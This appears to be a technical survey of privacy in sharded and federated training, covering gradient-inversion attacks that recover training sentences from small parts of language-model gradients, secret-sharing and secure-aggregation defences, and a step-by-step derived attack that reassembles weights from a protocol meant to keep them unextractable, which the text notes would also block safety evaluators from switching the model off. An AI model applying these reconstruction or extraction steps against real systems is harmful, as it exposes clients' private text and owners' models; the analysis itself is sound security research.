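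The experiments used BERT and ten random batches from each of three datasets of short sentences. Each pair of numbers in the table gives ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, then ROUGE-2, the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words. A perfect match scores 100.

| Gradient used | Share of parameters | CoLA | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% | 89.9 / 58.0 | 92.6 / 74.5 | 59.2 / 10.3 |
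| First transformer layer | 6.47% | 67.0 / 17.9 | 85.8 / 71.7 | 52.5 / 6.2 |
| Its key matrix | 0.54% | 81.8 / 25.1 | 91.4 / 74.9 | 59.8 / 11.0 |
| Its attention output matrix | 0.54% | 66.4 / 18.3 | 76.0 / 52.5 | 36.6 / 3.3 |

On two of the three datasets, the key matrix alone does about as well as the full gradient. It also beats the layer that contains it, even though an attacker with the whole layer could use the key matrix and ignore the rest. Either the search works better on some gradients than on others, or ten batches are too few to rank them. Middle layers leaked the most, and several single matrices there came close to the full gradient even on CoLA. An operator could cut BERT into 180 shards and still leave a complete matrix on one server.

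The scores drop quickly as batch size grows. With four CoLA sentences, the single-word score is 50.3 using the full gradient and 39.3 using the first layer's query matrix. The attacker recovers many of the words at this batch size but few of the sentences.

*DAGER* (2024) introduced an exact attack that needs only the query gradients of the first two attention layers, which cover about half a per cent of the seven billion parameters in the language model LLaMa-2 7B. The attack relies on the same low rank as SPEAR but doesn't need to separate mixtures, because the vocabulary is finite. Each column of the first query gradient is a mixture of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than the model's width (the length of an embedding), these mixtures fill only a small part of the space. The attacker tests every token in the vocabulary at every position and keeps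 those whose embeddings lie in that part. This finds every token in the client's text and almost certainly no others.

This gives the tokens at each position, and the attacker then uses the second layer's gradient to work out how they combine into sentences. In GPT-style models, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the attacker can extend each sentence one token at a time and keep the extensions that pass the same test. In BERT, the input at every position depends on the entire sentence, so the attacker must try whole sentences, and recovery gets worse at batches of about eight.

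*DAGER* reports that its attack recovered batches of 128 sentences on LLaMa-2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, with single-word scores above 98 on all three datasets. On the smaller GPT-2, with a width of 768, the score for Rotten Tomatoes fell from 98.0 with 32 sentences to 2.8 with 64, because the larger batch had too many tokens. Larger models therefore leak more. The attack also scored above 99 on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only with one sentence at a time.

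A coalition may not need the two complete matrices, because as many columns as there are tokens should usually span the same space. For a 20-token sentence in BERT, 20 columns from each layer come to 30,720 entries, or about 0.03 per cent of the model. This is inferred from the algebra, as the experiments used complete matrices. A coalition holding randomly scattered entries would first have to fill in the gaps to get complete columns.

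### Batches, local steps and convolutions

Defenders of sharding can reply that real clients don't send the gradient of one example. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2021) measured leakage layer by layer on six datasets and four models. Dense layers usually leaked the most, as the outer product would suggest, and combining more gradients significantly reduced the leakage. *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) repeats the attack of Li and colleagues and also finds that larger batches make it harder, but moderate ones don't eliminate the leak.

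The number of examples or tokens is a better guide to reconstruction risk than the nominal batch size. The 128 sentences recovered from LLaMa-2 were typically 4 to 27 words long. The 128 news articles in the GPT-Neo example total more than 100,000 tokens, far more than the width of any of these models. An update that covers all of those articles would defeat DAGER even if every server colluded, but a client that trains on a few short messages doesn't have this protection.

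Taking several local steps appears to add little protection. The update is then a sum of gradients from slightly different models, but in the first layer each gradient is a mixture of the same inputs, so the sum stays within the same span as long as the client keeps using the same examples. Mo and colleagues found that more epochs did not significantly reduce leakage. In *DAGER*, the attack still scored 95.4 for single words after a GPT-2 client trained on 16 sentences for ten epochs in batches of four (40 steps). Twenty epochs made no difference. Raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.2, presumably because the second layer's inputs then change more during training. *SPEAR++* reports that its attack also works with local steps, but it sets a lower standard of image quality for those tests.

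Convolutional networks are better protected. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and adds up the gradient from every position. For a 32 × 32 colour image, a 3 × 3 filter has 27 weights and about 1,000 positions, so one image behaves like a batch of 1,000 small patches, and the gradient matrix, with only 27 columns, has no low rank to exploit. A layer with 64 such filters has 1,728 weights, fewer than the image's 3,072 pixel values. Zhu and colleagues noted more generally that the features are far larger than the weights. Valadi and colleagues found gradient matching improbable for modern image classifiers even with the whole gradient, so the few-parameters argument is weak for convolutional image models.

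The case is stronger for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass each one through a dense layer. A common design has 196 patches of 768 numbers, so the rank is again low for a single image. *APRIL* (2021) presents an attack on these models that uses the position embedding, the parameters that record where each patch belongs.

### Hiding which parameter is which

All these attacks assume that the servers know which parameter each number belongs to. *Separation of Powers in Federated Learning* (Cheng, Eykholt and colleagues, 2021) describes TRUDA, a system designed to take this knowledge away. The clients share a random map that assigns each parameter to one of several servers. Before sending a shard, they shuffle its entries into an order that changes each round and is derived from a secret key and the round's identifier. Every client uses the same order, so the server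 can still average entry by entry, and the clients reverse the shuffle when they receive the result. The servers also run in encrypted virtual machines, but the shuffle is meant to protect the data even if an attacker breaks into all of them.

Shuffling prevents the division trick because a server can no longer identify which of its numbers come from the same neuron. In the embedding layer, the server might still be able to count the non-zero entries, but it couldn't identify the words they represent.

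Cheng and colleagues tested TRUDA against the attack of Zhu and colleagues and two of its early successors. They ran the original attack and one successor on 1,000 small colour images. With the full update in its normal order, the original produced recognisable pictures in 66.6 per cent of cases and the successor in 83.7 per cent. Neither produced any when the full update was shuffled, or when only 60 per cent of it was available, unshuffled. Cheng and colleagues conclude that losing even a very small fraction of the update makes such attacks ineffective. But the smallest loss they tested was 40 per cent, and they used published code for attacks designed for complete gradients. Li and colleagues succeeded with 0.54 per cent of the update by matching only the entries they had. Shuffling is therefore the more convincing part of TRUDA's protection.

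The shuffle's weakness is its key, which every client holds. Cheng and colleagues assume that clients are honest and that servers are separate parties. Where servers are also clients, as in ERIS, each server has the key and the shuffle hides nothing from it. A server may not need the key if it obtains the new model from the same round. It already has the averages in shuffled order, and the model contains the same averages in their original order. Most 32-bit values will occur only once in a shard, so the server could match the two lists to recover that round's order and unshuffle every client's update. Cheng and colleagues keep the unshuffled model from the servers, so a server would need a leak, a colluding client or a published model to obtain it.

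Other shuffles hide which client sent a value instead of which parameter it belongs to. *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2026) shows that a server can undo these shuffles if it has a small sample of data similar to the target client's. Even when a trusted party shuffles each parameter separately among the clients, the server can go through the final layer one parameter at a time and keep whichever client's value makes the model most accurate on the sample. The attack doesn't apply directly to TRUDA, where the server knows the sender but not the position. In both cases, though, the server receives the true values and is missing only the sender or the position, so the protection fails if the attacker can work out the missing information another way.

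## The case for shares that reveal nothing below a set number of servers

Plain sharding, even with shuffling, gives servers the true values of an update. Secret sharing, a branch of cryptography dating from 1979, replaces those values with coded shares that reveal nothing about them to any group of colluding servers up to a chosen size.

### Hiding a number on a line

Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme uses a finite field, a set of numbers whose arithmetic wraps round. In the field of whole numbers from 0 to 10, for example, arithmetic wraps at 11, so 8 + 5 = 2. To store the number 7 with three servers without any one of them learning it, a client picks a random slope, say 3, and sends server x the value 7 + 3x. Servers 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 2 and 5.

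Server 2 holds only the line's value at x = 2, which is 2. For each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one slope fits that value, and the client picked the slope at random, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. Any two servers can recover the secret by combining their shares. Servers 1 and 2 hold 10 and 2, so the slope is 3, because 10 + 3 wraps round to 2. Subtracting 3 from 10 then gives the secret, 7.

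To withstand t colluders, the client replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree t whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Any t shares fit every possible secret equally well, so more computing power doesn't help t colluders. Any t + 1 shares determine the polynomial and therefore the secret.

The drawback is that each share is as large as the secret. Any t colluding servers can't rule out any value of the secret, but one more share determines it, so that share must have at least as many possible values as the secret. With ten servers, a client uploads ten times the size of its update.

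### Ramp schemes

A ramp scheme makes the shares smaller by hiding L numbers in one polynomial. Up to t shares reveal nothing, t + L shares reveal everything, and each share is 1/L the size of the secret. *Private Aggregation in Hierarchical Wireless Federated Learning with Partial and Full Collusion* (Egger, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any scheme with these two thresholds and A servers, the shares together are at least A/L times as large as the secret, which is the total a ramp scheme reaches.

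Plain sharding is the case t = 0 and L = A, where the total upload is the same size as the update and even one server learns something about it. With ten servers, a designer can instead choose t = 3 and L = 7. The client cuts its update into seven pieces and adds three random pieces of the same length. At each position, it fits a polynomial of degree 9 through the ten numbers, one from each piece, then evaluates it at ten new points and sends one result to each server. The total upload is 10/7 the size of the update, or 43 per cent more than with plain sharding.

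| Colluders out of ten | Plain sharding | Ramp, t = 3 and L = 7 | Shamir, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 14% | 100% |
| 7 | 70% | 57% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 86% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Upload, in updates | 1 | 1.43 | 10 |

The percentages for the ramp scheme measure how much of the secret the colluders know, and in a carelessly built scheme that amount can consist of complete entries. Suppose t = 1 and L = 2, and the client hides the entries a and b in the polynomial r + ax + bx², where r is random. One share reveals nothing, because r masks a and b, and three shares reveal everything. But two colluders with the shares for x = 1 and x = −1 can subtract one from the other to get 2a, and therefore a. In a dense layer, a single neuron's entries can contain a complete training example, so a fourth colluder who reveals a seventh of the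 true entries could be enough for reconstruction.

The polynomial through ten points avoids this. If the update's entries are uniformly distributed over the field, any ten of the polynomial's values, whether shares or entries, are independent. Four colluders then know one equation that links seven entries, but nothing about any six of them. Cryptographers call this a strong ramp scheme.

Real updates are not evenly spread over the field, though. Suppose the entries are 16-bit numbers and the field has 128 bits. Seven entries have 2¹¹² possible combinations, while the colluders' equation can take about 2¹²⁸ values, so usually only one combination fits. With seven unknowns, standard lattice algorithms should find it quickly. The collusion threshold is then four, although the table suggests that four colluders have only 14 per cent of the update. In a 20-bit field, which is large enough for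 the sum of ten such entries, the same calculation gives a threshold of nine, or lower if the entries are predictable. A designer can therefore rely on secrecy against up to t colluders, but can't assume that the risk rises gradually with each additional one.

### Adding shares without opening them

Coded shares suit federated learning because servers can add them without decoding them. Suppose a second client hides the number 2 with a slope of 6:

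| | Secret | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First client | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Second client | 2 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Sum | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Each server adds up its own column modulo 11. These sums, shown in the bottom row, lie on the line 9 + 9x, so any two servers can recover the total, 9, without decoding the 7 or the 2. Kadhe, Rajaraman and colleagues (2020), in *FASTSECAGG*, call this property linearity. It also holds for weighted sums, which are all that federated averaging needs.

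Coding can hide the training data itself from the machines that compute on it, but that takes many more machines. In Lagrange coded computing, the owner cuts the data into K parts and fits a polynomial through these and T random parts, so that T colluding workers learn nothing. The polynomial has degree K + T − 1. If each worker applies a function of degree D to its share, the results lie on a polynomial of degree D(K + T − 1), and decoding takes one more point than that:

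number of workers = D(K + T − 1) + 1

With seven parts and three colluders, addition (D = 1) takes ten workers, the same ten servers as above. The gradient of a linear regression multiplies the data by itself (D = 2), so it takes 19 workers, or 28 if the weights are coded too. The ReLU activations of a neural network are not polynomials, so they would need a polynomial approximation, and each additional layer multiplies the degree. Letting clients train on their own uncoded data and coding only the updates takes much less computing power.

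### DisAgg

Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026), in *DISAGG*, built a system of this kind for phones. A central server coordinates it, and a random committee of clients, called aggregators, holds the shares. A training iteration runs as follows:

1. The clients send their public keys to the central server, which draws the committee.
2. Every other client trains on its data, cuts its update into ρ pieces and adds t_c random ones. It computes one share for each aggregator, encrypts it with that aggregator's key and sends it through the central server.
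3. Each aggregator decrypts its shares, adds them up and returns the sum.
4. Once t_r aggregators have answered, the central server decodes the total.

The corruption threshold t_c is the secrecy threshold, the reconstruction threshold t_r is the number of shares needed to decode, and ρ is their difference. If no more than t_c aggregators collude, even with the central server, they learn nothing about any single update beyond what the total reveals. Mehmood and colleagues call this information-theoretic security, meaning that it holds against unlimited computing power. The shares have this property, but the central server carries all of them in encrypted form, so the protection against that server is only as strong as the encryption.

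With 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, DisAgg was 4.6 times as fast as OPA, an earlier protocol in which the committee holds shares of short keys rather than of whole updates. With smaller groups of clients, it was 3.2 times as fast for 10,000 parameters and only 10 per cent faster for 1,000. Mehmood and colleagues measured the computation time but estimated the communication time from data volumes and typical 5G speeds.

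Clients and the central server do less work, but the aggregators download far more. For a million clients and a million parameters, Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each aggregator downloads over 12 gigabytes per iteration, compared with 32 megabytes in OPA. Downloading the 12 gigabytes takes ten minutes at the assumed 20 megabytes per second. A larger committee can reduce the download to about 269 megabytes while keeping the system three times as fast as OPA. However, their formula then requires ρ to be about 59,000 and the committee to be larger than ρ.

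The figure for the 12-gigabyte case looks too optimistic. It uses 1,607 aggregators and ρ = 1,331, which leaves 276 aggregators, or 17 per cent, to cover colluders and dropouts combined, but the stated setting allows for 30 per cent. Allowing for 30 per cent with the same ρ would require a committee of at least 1,900 members.

### Several servers and no centre

In DisAgg, one central server learns the total. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Unreliable Communication Links* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system without a central server, which is closer to sharded training. Clients send coded shares to H servers, the servers add the shares, and the clients download the results and decode the total. Up to T_h colluding servers learn nothing about any update, and they don't learn the total either.

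Each client may fail to reach up to s of the servers. Liang and colleagues prove that the secrecy threshold can then be at most H − 2s − 1, and that the smallest possible upload is

H / (H − 2s − T_h)

updates. A failed link counts twice because one client's share may be missing at s servers, while another client can't hear from s different ones. With ten servers, three colluders and no failures, the formula gives the same 10/7 as the ramp scheme.

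Liang and colleagues also let clients read whatever is on the servers they reach. If updates were protected by shares alone, a client could collect enough shares to decode another client's update. To prevent this, each pair of clients agrees on a random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own before coding. This scheme achieves the smallest possible upload, but the download can be very large. With ten servers, one failed link per client, three colluding servers and 50 clients, each client downloads about 70 times the size of an update. Grouping the servers reduces the download but increases the upload and lowers the number of colluders the scheme can withstand.

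A bound on the number of colluders treats all coalitions of the same size alike, which is a poor fit if one company runs five of the ten servers. *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the designer list which inputs need protection from which coalitions. In its example, seven users connect to three servers, and two of the users need protection from each server even if it colludes with four of the other five users. The paper gives the minimum communication for every such list and the minimum secret key for most of them.

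However, their coalitions consist of one server and any set of users, so the theorem doesn't cover several servers that pool what they receive. It also relies on a trusted key server. Older secret-sharing methods can do something similar for coalitions of servers. If two companies run five servers each, a client can split its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it and give one to each company. One company's five servers then learn nothing about the update, but two servers with different owners may learn all of it. A long list of coalitions requires many vectors. Covering all 120 groups of three out of ten servers takes 120, of which each server stores 84.

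### Masks that cancel within a group

Pairwise masks can also protect updates without any coding across servers. In *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, Panth and Nigam (2026) put banks into random groups of, for example, 20. They call these groups shards, although every bank still sends a full-length update. Each pair of banks in a group shares a secret key and expands it into a mask as long as the update. One bank adds the mask and the other subtracts it, so all masks cancel in the group's sum.

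If the server colludes with 18 of the 20 banks, they can remove every mask except the one that the two honest banks share, so they learn only the sum of those two banks' updates. If 19 banks collude, they can subtract their own updates from the total to get the last bank's update, but no protocol that reveals an exact total can prevent that. Panth and Nigam therefore prove privacy for one round against the server and up to 18 banks, assuming the key exchange is secure.

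Splitting 1,000 banks into groups of 20 cuts the number of key exchanges from 499,500 to 9,500. But the masks cancel within each group, so the server can compute each group's sum separately. This means each bank's update is hidden among 20 updates instead of 1,000.

### Traffic and rounding

Critics of coded aggregation point first to its traffic. *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the overhead of existing committee designs still grows with the number of clients. With few servers and a moderate t, the ramp scheme adds a modest amount of traffic. An update to the GPT-Neo model from the ERIS experiments is 5.2 gigabytes. With ten servers and t = 3, its shares would total 7.4 gigabytes at the same precision.

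Using a large field can add more traffic than the coding does. DisAgg stores each entry in 128 bits, which Mehmood and colleagues attribute to the security requirements of Shamir's scheme. But the scheme's secrecy doesn't depend on the size of the field, and it holds even in a field with 11 elements. The field only needs to have more elements than the number of points in use and be large enough to hold the largest sum. Since DisAgg rounds the updates so that their sum fits in 53 bits, a 64-bit field would halve the traffic.

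Compression is harder to combine with coding. In the compressed version of ERIS, each client keeps its own random selection of entries. Servers can't add coded shares of these updates unless the clients fill the gaps with zeros, which cancels the saving. In each round, all clients could keep the same random entries, but then the errors from dropped entries would no longer average out across clients.

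Coding also requires whole numbers, so a client has to clip its entries to a fixed range, scale them up and round them. Sharded training then loses the exact match with the single-server model that plain shards provide. Mehmood and colleagues found the loss of accuracy negligible with fields of at least 32 bits. Egger and colleagues add that training often tolerates much coarser rounding, down to one bit per entry in some compression schemes.

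### Dropouts

The decoded total is meaningless unless every server adds shares from the same set of clients. In DisAgg, the central server ensures this by forwarding shares from the same surviving clients to every aggregator.

The scheme needs spare shares to cover servers that drop out, and these leave less room for the update. The next table applies this to ten servers and t = 3. The link figures come from Liang and colleagues' formula.

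| Failures to withstand | L | Upload, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1.43 |
| One server | 6 | 1.67 |
| Two servers, or one link per client | 5 | 2 |
| Four servers, or two links per client | 3 | 3.33 |
| Six servers, or three links per client | 1 | 10 |

Kadhe and colleagues reduce computation by designing their scheme to withstand only random dropouts, since phones mostly drop out by accident. The scheme still protects against every coalition up to a fixed size, such as 10 per cent of the parties, because an adversary picks which parties to corrupt.

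Dropouts are more dangerous for pairwise masks. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2022) says that tolerating them makes secure aggregation substantially more complex. If a bank disconnects in Panth and Nigam's protocol, the other members of its group send the server the keys they share with it, so that the server can remove the leftover masks. If the bank's masked update then arrives late, even an honest-but-curious server can use the same keys to read it. A second mask, known only to the bank until the server has settled who dropped out, would prevent this.

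### Servers that cheat

Coded shares provably limit what colluding servers can learn, but they don't stop a server from returning a wrong sum. One spare share is also enough to detect a single false sum, because the returned values no longer lie on a polynomial of the right degree. Identifying and correcting the false sum takes two spare shares, which with ten servers and t = 3 again leaves L = 5 and doubles the upload.

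A malicious central server is a greater threat in DisAgg because it selects the committee. If it picks only its accomplices, no secrecy threshold will help. Mehmood and colleagues suggest using public randomness to select the committee instead. The server could also pretend that all clients but one had dropped out, and the total would then be that client's update. To prevent this, honest aggregators must refuse to return a sum over too few clients and must agree on which clients it covers.

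### What the opened total reveals

No secrecy threshold covers the total, because training needs it. In Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, the other clients' updates act as noise that hides each client's contribution. When N clients each send the gradient of B examples, the total of one round reveals at most

d\* · [C / ((N − 1)B) + ½ log(N / (N − 1))]

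about any one client's update. Here d\* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and C depends on their distribution. In bits, the second term in the brackets is 0.5 for two clients, 0.037 for 20 and 0.007 for 100. The leakage bound therefore falls roughly in proportion to the number of clients, but it grows with the number of rounds. Colluding clients don't count towards N.

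In experiments with CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, the estimated leakage was below 5 per cent of the information in a batch. Elkordy and colleagues made this estimate with a neural network trained to find a lower bound on the leakage, so the true figure may be higher. The theorem assumes that all clients' data come from the same distribution and, for the version above, that the gradient's components are independent after a rescaling. If one client's data are unusual, they are less well hidden among the others'.

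For language models, an average of this kind can be misleading. If clients send plain gradients, the total for eight clients with 16 sentences each equals one client's gradient for all 128 sentences, up to a known factor. *DAGER* reports almost complete recovery of batches of that size from LLaMa-2 7B. Anyone who sees the total could run the same attack and read the sentences, although they wouldn't learn which client each sentence came from. More clients or longer texts would defeat this attack. Guaranteeing privacy for individual records would require added noise, which Mehmood and colleagues recommend combining with secure aggregation.

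### Secure aggregation inside each shard

Fenoglio and colleagues suggest running secure aggregation separately inside each shard of ERIS. With pairwise masks, for example, each client masks its update before cutting it into shards. Each server adds up the masked entries it receives, the masks cancel, and the result is the same shard of the new model as without masking. Colluding servers then learn only their part of the total and no single client's entries. With ten clients and GPT-Neo's 1.3 billion parameters, each client has to generate 11.7 billion mask values per round. ERIS's compression also conflicts with the masks, which cancel only where both clients in a pair send a value for the same entry.

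Masking protects single updates better than a ramp scheme with t = 3, because the masks hide each update even if all ten servers collude. The protection depends instead on how many clients collude. The servers in ERIS are also clients, so nine colluders out of ten can still work out the last update by subtracting their own updates from the total.

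## The case that one attacker can collect the shards over time

A secrecy threshold is set as a number of servers, so in an open network one attacker can exceed any threshold by running enough of them under different names. Even an attacker with a single server can copy its shard, leave, and rejoin under a new name to get another shard. Client updates are poor targets for this second method because each one passes through the network only once, but a finished model stays the same for months, which leaves plenty of time to collect its shards.

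### Why the weights have to stay secret

Unextractable Protocol Models, which Long and colleagues designed against this attack, comes from Pluralis Research, a company that plans to pay contributors from the model's income. Long (2024) explains in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this plan requires secret weights, because anyone who had them all could run the model in one data centre more cheaply than the network can. A share in the network's income would then be worth little. Long therefore required that extracting a usable model take more computing power than training one from scratch.

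The 2026 paper uses a softer measure, the excludability ratio: the cost of obtaining an equivalent model through an attack divided by the cost of training the original. Long and colleagues consider a model with a ratio above 0.1 very likely to be out of an attacker's reach. They also concede that unextractable weights would prevent safety evaluators from inspecting the model or switching it off.

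### Rejoining until every stage is covered

The model is a pipeline of S stages, so S is the shard count here. Each stage has R replicas on different computers, or nodes, in case some drop out. The protocol fills these RS slots at random from a larger pool, of which the attacker owns a fraction p. The chance that the attacker has held every stage at least once within T time steps follows in three steps:

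1. A given slot goes to someone else with probability 1 − p.
2. Over T steps, a stage offers RT slots. The attacker misses all of them with probability (1 − p)^(RT), and so holds the stage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(RT).
3. For all S stages, the probability is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

When pRT is small, the bracket is close to pRT, which gives the approximation (pRT)^S. The derivation treats the stages as independent and assumes that the protocol redraws every slot at every step. With p = 0.001, S = 8 and R = 10, the two formulas give:

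| Time steps | Approximation | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 7 in a billion |
| 50 | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 100% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 656,100% | 67% |
| 1,000 | meaningless | over 99.9% |

The approximation is therefore useful only while the result is far below one. In it, p and T appear only as a product, so an attacker with half as many nodes needs twice as many steps. This is why a small p only delays the attacker. Extra replicas help the attacker just as extra copies of a shard do in update aggregation.

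### Transforms that expire

Cryptographers solved a similar problem in secret sharing by refreshing the shares. In the earlier example, a client hid the number 7 on the line 7 + 3x, with arithmetic that wraps at 11. If the servers add a random line through zero, such as 4x, the line becomes 7 + 7x and the secret is still 7. An attacker who combines server 1's old share, 10, with server 2's new share, also 10, gets a flat line and the wrong secret, 10.

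Long and colleagues do something similar with the stages of a neural network. At regular intervals, each stage generates a random invertible matrix T. It multiplies its output weights by T and sends T to the next stage, which multiplies its input weights by the inverse. The two multiplications cancel, so the network still computes the same function.

Suppose stage 1 outputs the numbers 3 and 1, and stage 2 computes twice the first plus five times the second, which is 11. A quarter-turn changes stage 1's output to −1 and 3, and stage 2's weights to −5 and 2. The result is still 11, but an attacker who feeds the old output, 3 and 1, into the new weights gets −13.

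To join copies from different times, the attacker needs the bridge matrix, which is the product of all the transforms in between. A node receives the transforms made while it holds a stage, so an attacker can join neighbouring stages copied one step apart. The protocol makes newcomers wait two steps so that a node can't switch stages that quickly.

Transformers also have skip connections, which carry a stage's input past its main computation and add it to the output. The matrix on this path depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage. Long and colleagues conclude that an attacker must get all S stages within three consecutive steps. There are T − 2 such windows, and the attacker holds a given stage in one of them with probability of about 3pR. The chance of success is then roughly

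(T − 2)(3pR)^S

For p = 0.001, S = 8 and T = 100, the simplified formula gives about 6 in 100 billion with ten replicas and 0.6 per cent with a hundred. With 300 replicas it gives 42, which is invalid because a probability can't exceed 1. The unsimplified formula gives 0.2 per cent with a hundred replicas and 78 per cent with 300.

Under this formula, an attacker with half as many nodes needs 256 times as many steps, so a small p now gives real protection. But if the protocol applies a transform every 30 seconds, as in the paper's inference example, a hundred steps take only 50 minutes, and a year has about a million steps. The attacker's chance of succeeding within a year is still below one in a million with ten replicas, but with a hundred, the attacker would succeed after 17 days on average if the protocol really redrew every slot each time.

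### Matching the stages in pairs

The requirement that all stages come from the same three steps seems too strict. The transforms at a stage's entrance multiply its skip matrix from one side, and those at its exit multiply it from the other. An attacker can correct one side without touching the other, so each stage only has to fit its neighbours. Two nodes are enough for this:

1. One node holds stage 1 while the other holds stage 2, so the two copies fit.
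2. The first node leaves and rejoins under new names until it lands on stage 3. The second stays in stage 2 and records every transform at both ends.
3. The attacker uses these transforms to update the old copy of stage 1, so that it fits the current stage 2, which in turn fits stage 3.
4. The second node now leaves to look for stage 4 while the first stays in stage 3, and so on up the pipeline.

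If every new identity lands on one of eight stages at random, collecting all the shards takes about eight tries per stage, or around 60 in total. The collusion threshold would then be two nodes at a time, compared with one when there are no transforms. The attacker has to move only one of the two nodes at a time, although Long and colleagues argue that it would have to switch all its nodes at once and hope that two land on neighbouring stages. Their advice to keep each node in its first stage helps the attacker hold the other node in place. Their rule that the longest-waiting nodes join first would slow the attack, especially if the queue is long.

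The attacker can also leave stage 2 and return later. Each transformer stage contains a normalisation matrix that training never changes and that accumulates only the entrance transforms. If E(10) and E(50) are its values at steps 10 and 50, then

E(10) · E(50)⁻¹ = T(11) · T(12) · … · T(50)

which is the bridge matrix. Two copies of the same stage therefore reveal how to convert between their times. The attacker only needs to have held each pair of neighbouring stages close together once, at any point. Long and colleagues give a formula for this weaker condition, but apply it only to networks without skip connections:

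[1 − (1 − w²)^(T−2)]^(S−1), where w = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

The next table compares the three conditions for p = 0.001, S = 8 and T = 100, using the full formulas.

| Replicas per stage | No transforms | All stages within three steps | Each neighbouring pair within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 6 in 100 billion | 3 in 100 million |
| 30 | 67% | 3 in 10 million | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 99% |

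These figures are rough because they treat overlapping windows and pairs as independent. With ten replicas, the chance in the last column passes one half after about 2,700 steps, or less than a day at one transform every 30 seconds.

This attack is deduced from the published equations, and Long and colleagues report no test of it. It should reconstruct a finished model exactly, because only the transforms still change the model's weights. Early in training, the first shards copied would be out of date by the time the attacker had copied the last one.

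### Tests on small language models

Long and colleagues first checked that the transforms leave the model intact by applying 10,000 of them to the language models Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a value of 20 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The Jensen–Shannon measure of the change in output probabilities stayed below 0.00004.

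In 16-bit arithmetic, rounding errors eventually made the models unusable, but keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk solved this. At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover about three and a half days of service.

The overhead is modest. For Llama 3.2 1B at that rate, Long and colleagues report increases of 3 per cent in response time, 0.1 per cent in traffic and 10 per cent in graphics memory. Applying a transform every 100 steps during training added 1.6 per cent to the time and less than 1 per cent to the memory.

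They also trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens, and the final losses with and without transforms differed by at most 0.01. These runs used orthogonal transforms, which preserve lengths, and the Muon optimiser. The system does not support the widely used Adam optimiser because Adam keeps an average of squared gradients. Squaring removes the signs, which the system needs to convert the average after a transform.

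To test extraction, Long and colleagues assumed that the attacker had copied every stage, but at different times. They treated each layer of Llama 3.2 1B as a stage and mismatched the boundaries between layers. The stitched model started with a perplexity above 60,000, comparable to that of a network with random weights. They then fine-tuned it on web text.

Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the tokens that training from scratch would need. Reaching 17 took at least 80 per cent of 20 billion tokens, the amount they consider optimal for a model of this size. These fractions are far above the 0.1 ratio but below the standard that Long set in 2024, under which extraction had to take more resources than training from scratch.

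The 60 per cent figure is for the attack that Long and colleagues tried, and another attack may need less. A single matrix at each boundary would repair the stitched model exactly, so an attacker could freeze the copied weights and train only those matrices, which have about 4.2 million entries each in this model. Long and colleagues report no such test. They also give no results for models with only a few mismatched boundaries, although they mention that the best learning rate for these was closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who has one matched set of stages 1 to 4 and another of stages 5 to 8 has only one boundary left to repair.

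Another attack uses activations, the intermediate results passed between stages. If the same input goes through the network at two times, the attacker can compare the activations at a stage boundary and solve for the bridge matrix. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because inputs reach nodes at random. The attacker could instead inject the same false activations both times, but Long and colleagues argue that comparing each node's output with its replicas' outputs would expose this. They did not test either claim.

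All their experiments ran on single machines and did not cover a real network with nodes coming and going, or leaks through timing and other side channels. The authors all work at Pluralis Research, whose business depends on the system being secure, so attacks by independent researchers would be especially valuable.

### When one stage is missing

An attacker may not need all S stages. Long and colleagues mention that someone with most of the weights could freeze them and train the missing ones, but they do not measure how much training this would take.

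Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested a similar approach on image classifiers with 8 to 21 layers. They simulated an attacker who had recovered the first few layers of a network from a device's power consumption. The attacker kept these layers, reset the others to random values and fine-tuned the network on labelled photographs. For these networks, the attacker could come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy without having every layer, and needed fewer photographs the more layers they had.

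For language models, the most encouraging evidence for an attacker comes from research on hardware failures. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, rebuild a lost stage by averaging the weights of the stages before and after it:

new stage = (a × stage before + b × stage after) / (a + b)

where a and b are the squared sizes of the two stages' latest gradients. Training then continues as usual. They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in six stages, with a 16 per cent chance of a stage failure per hour. After 30,000 training iterations, the model had a perplexity of 17.59, compared with 16.07 for a model that had lost nothing.

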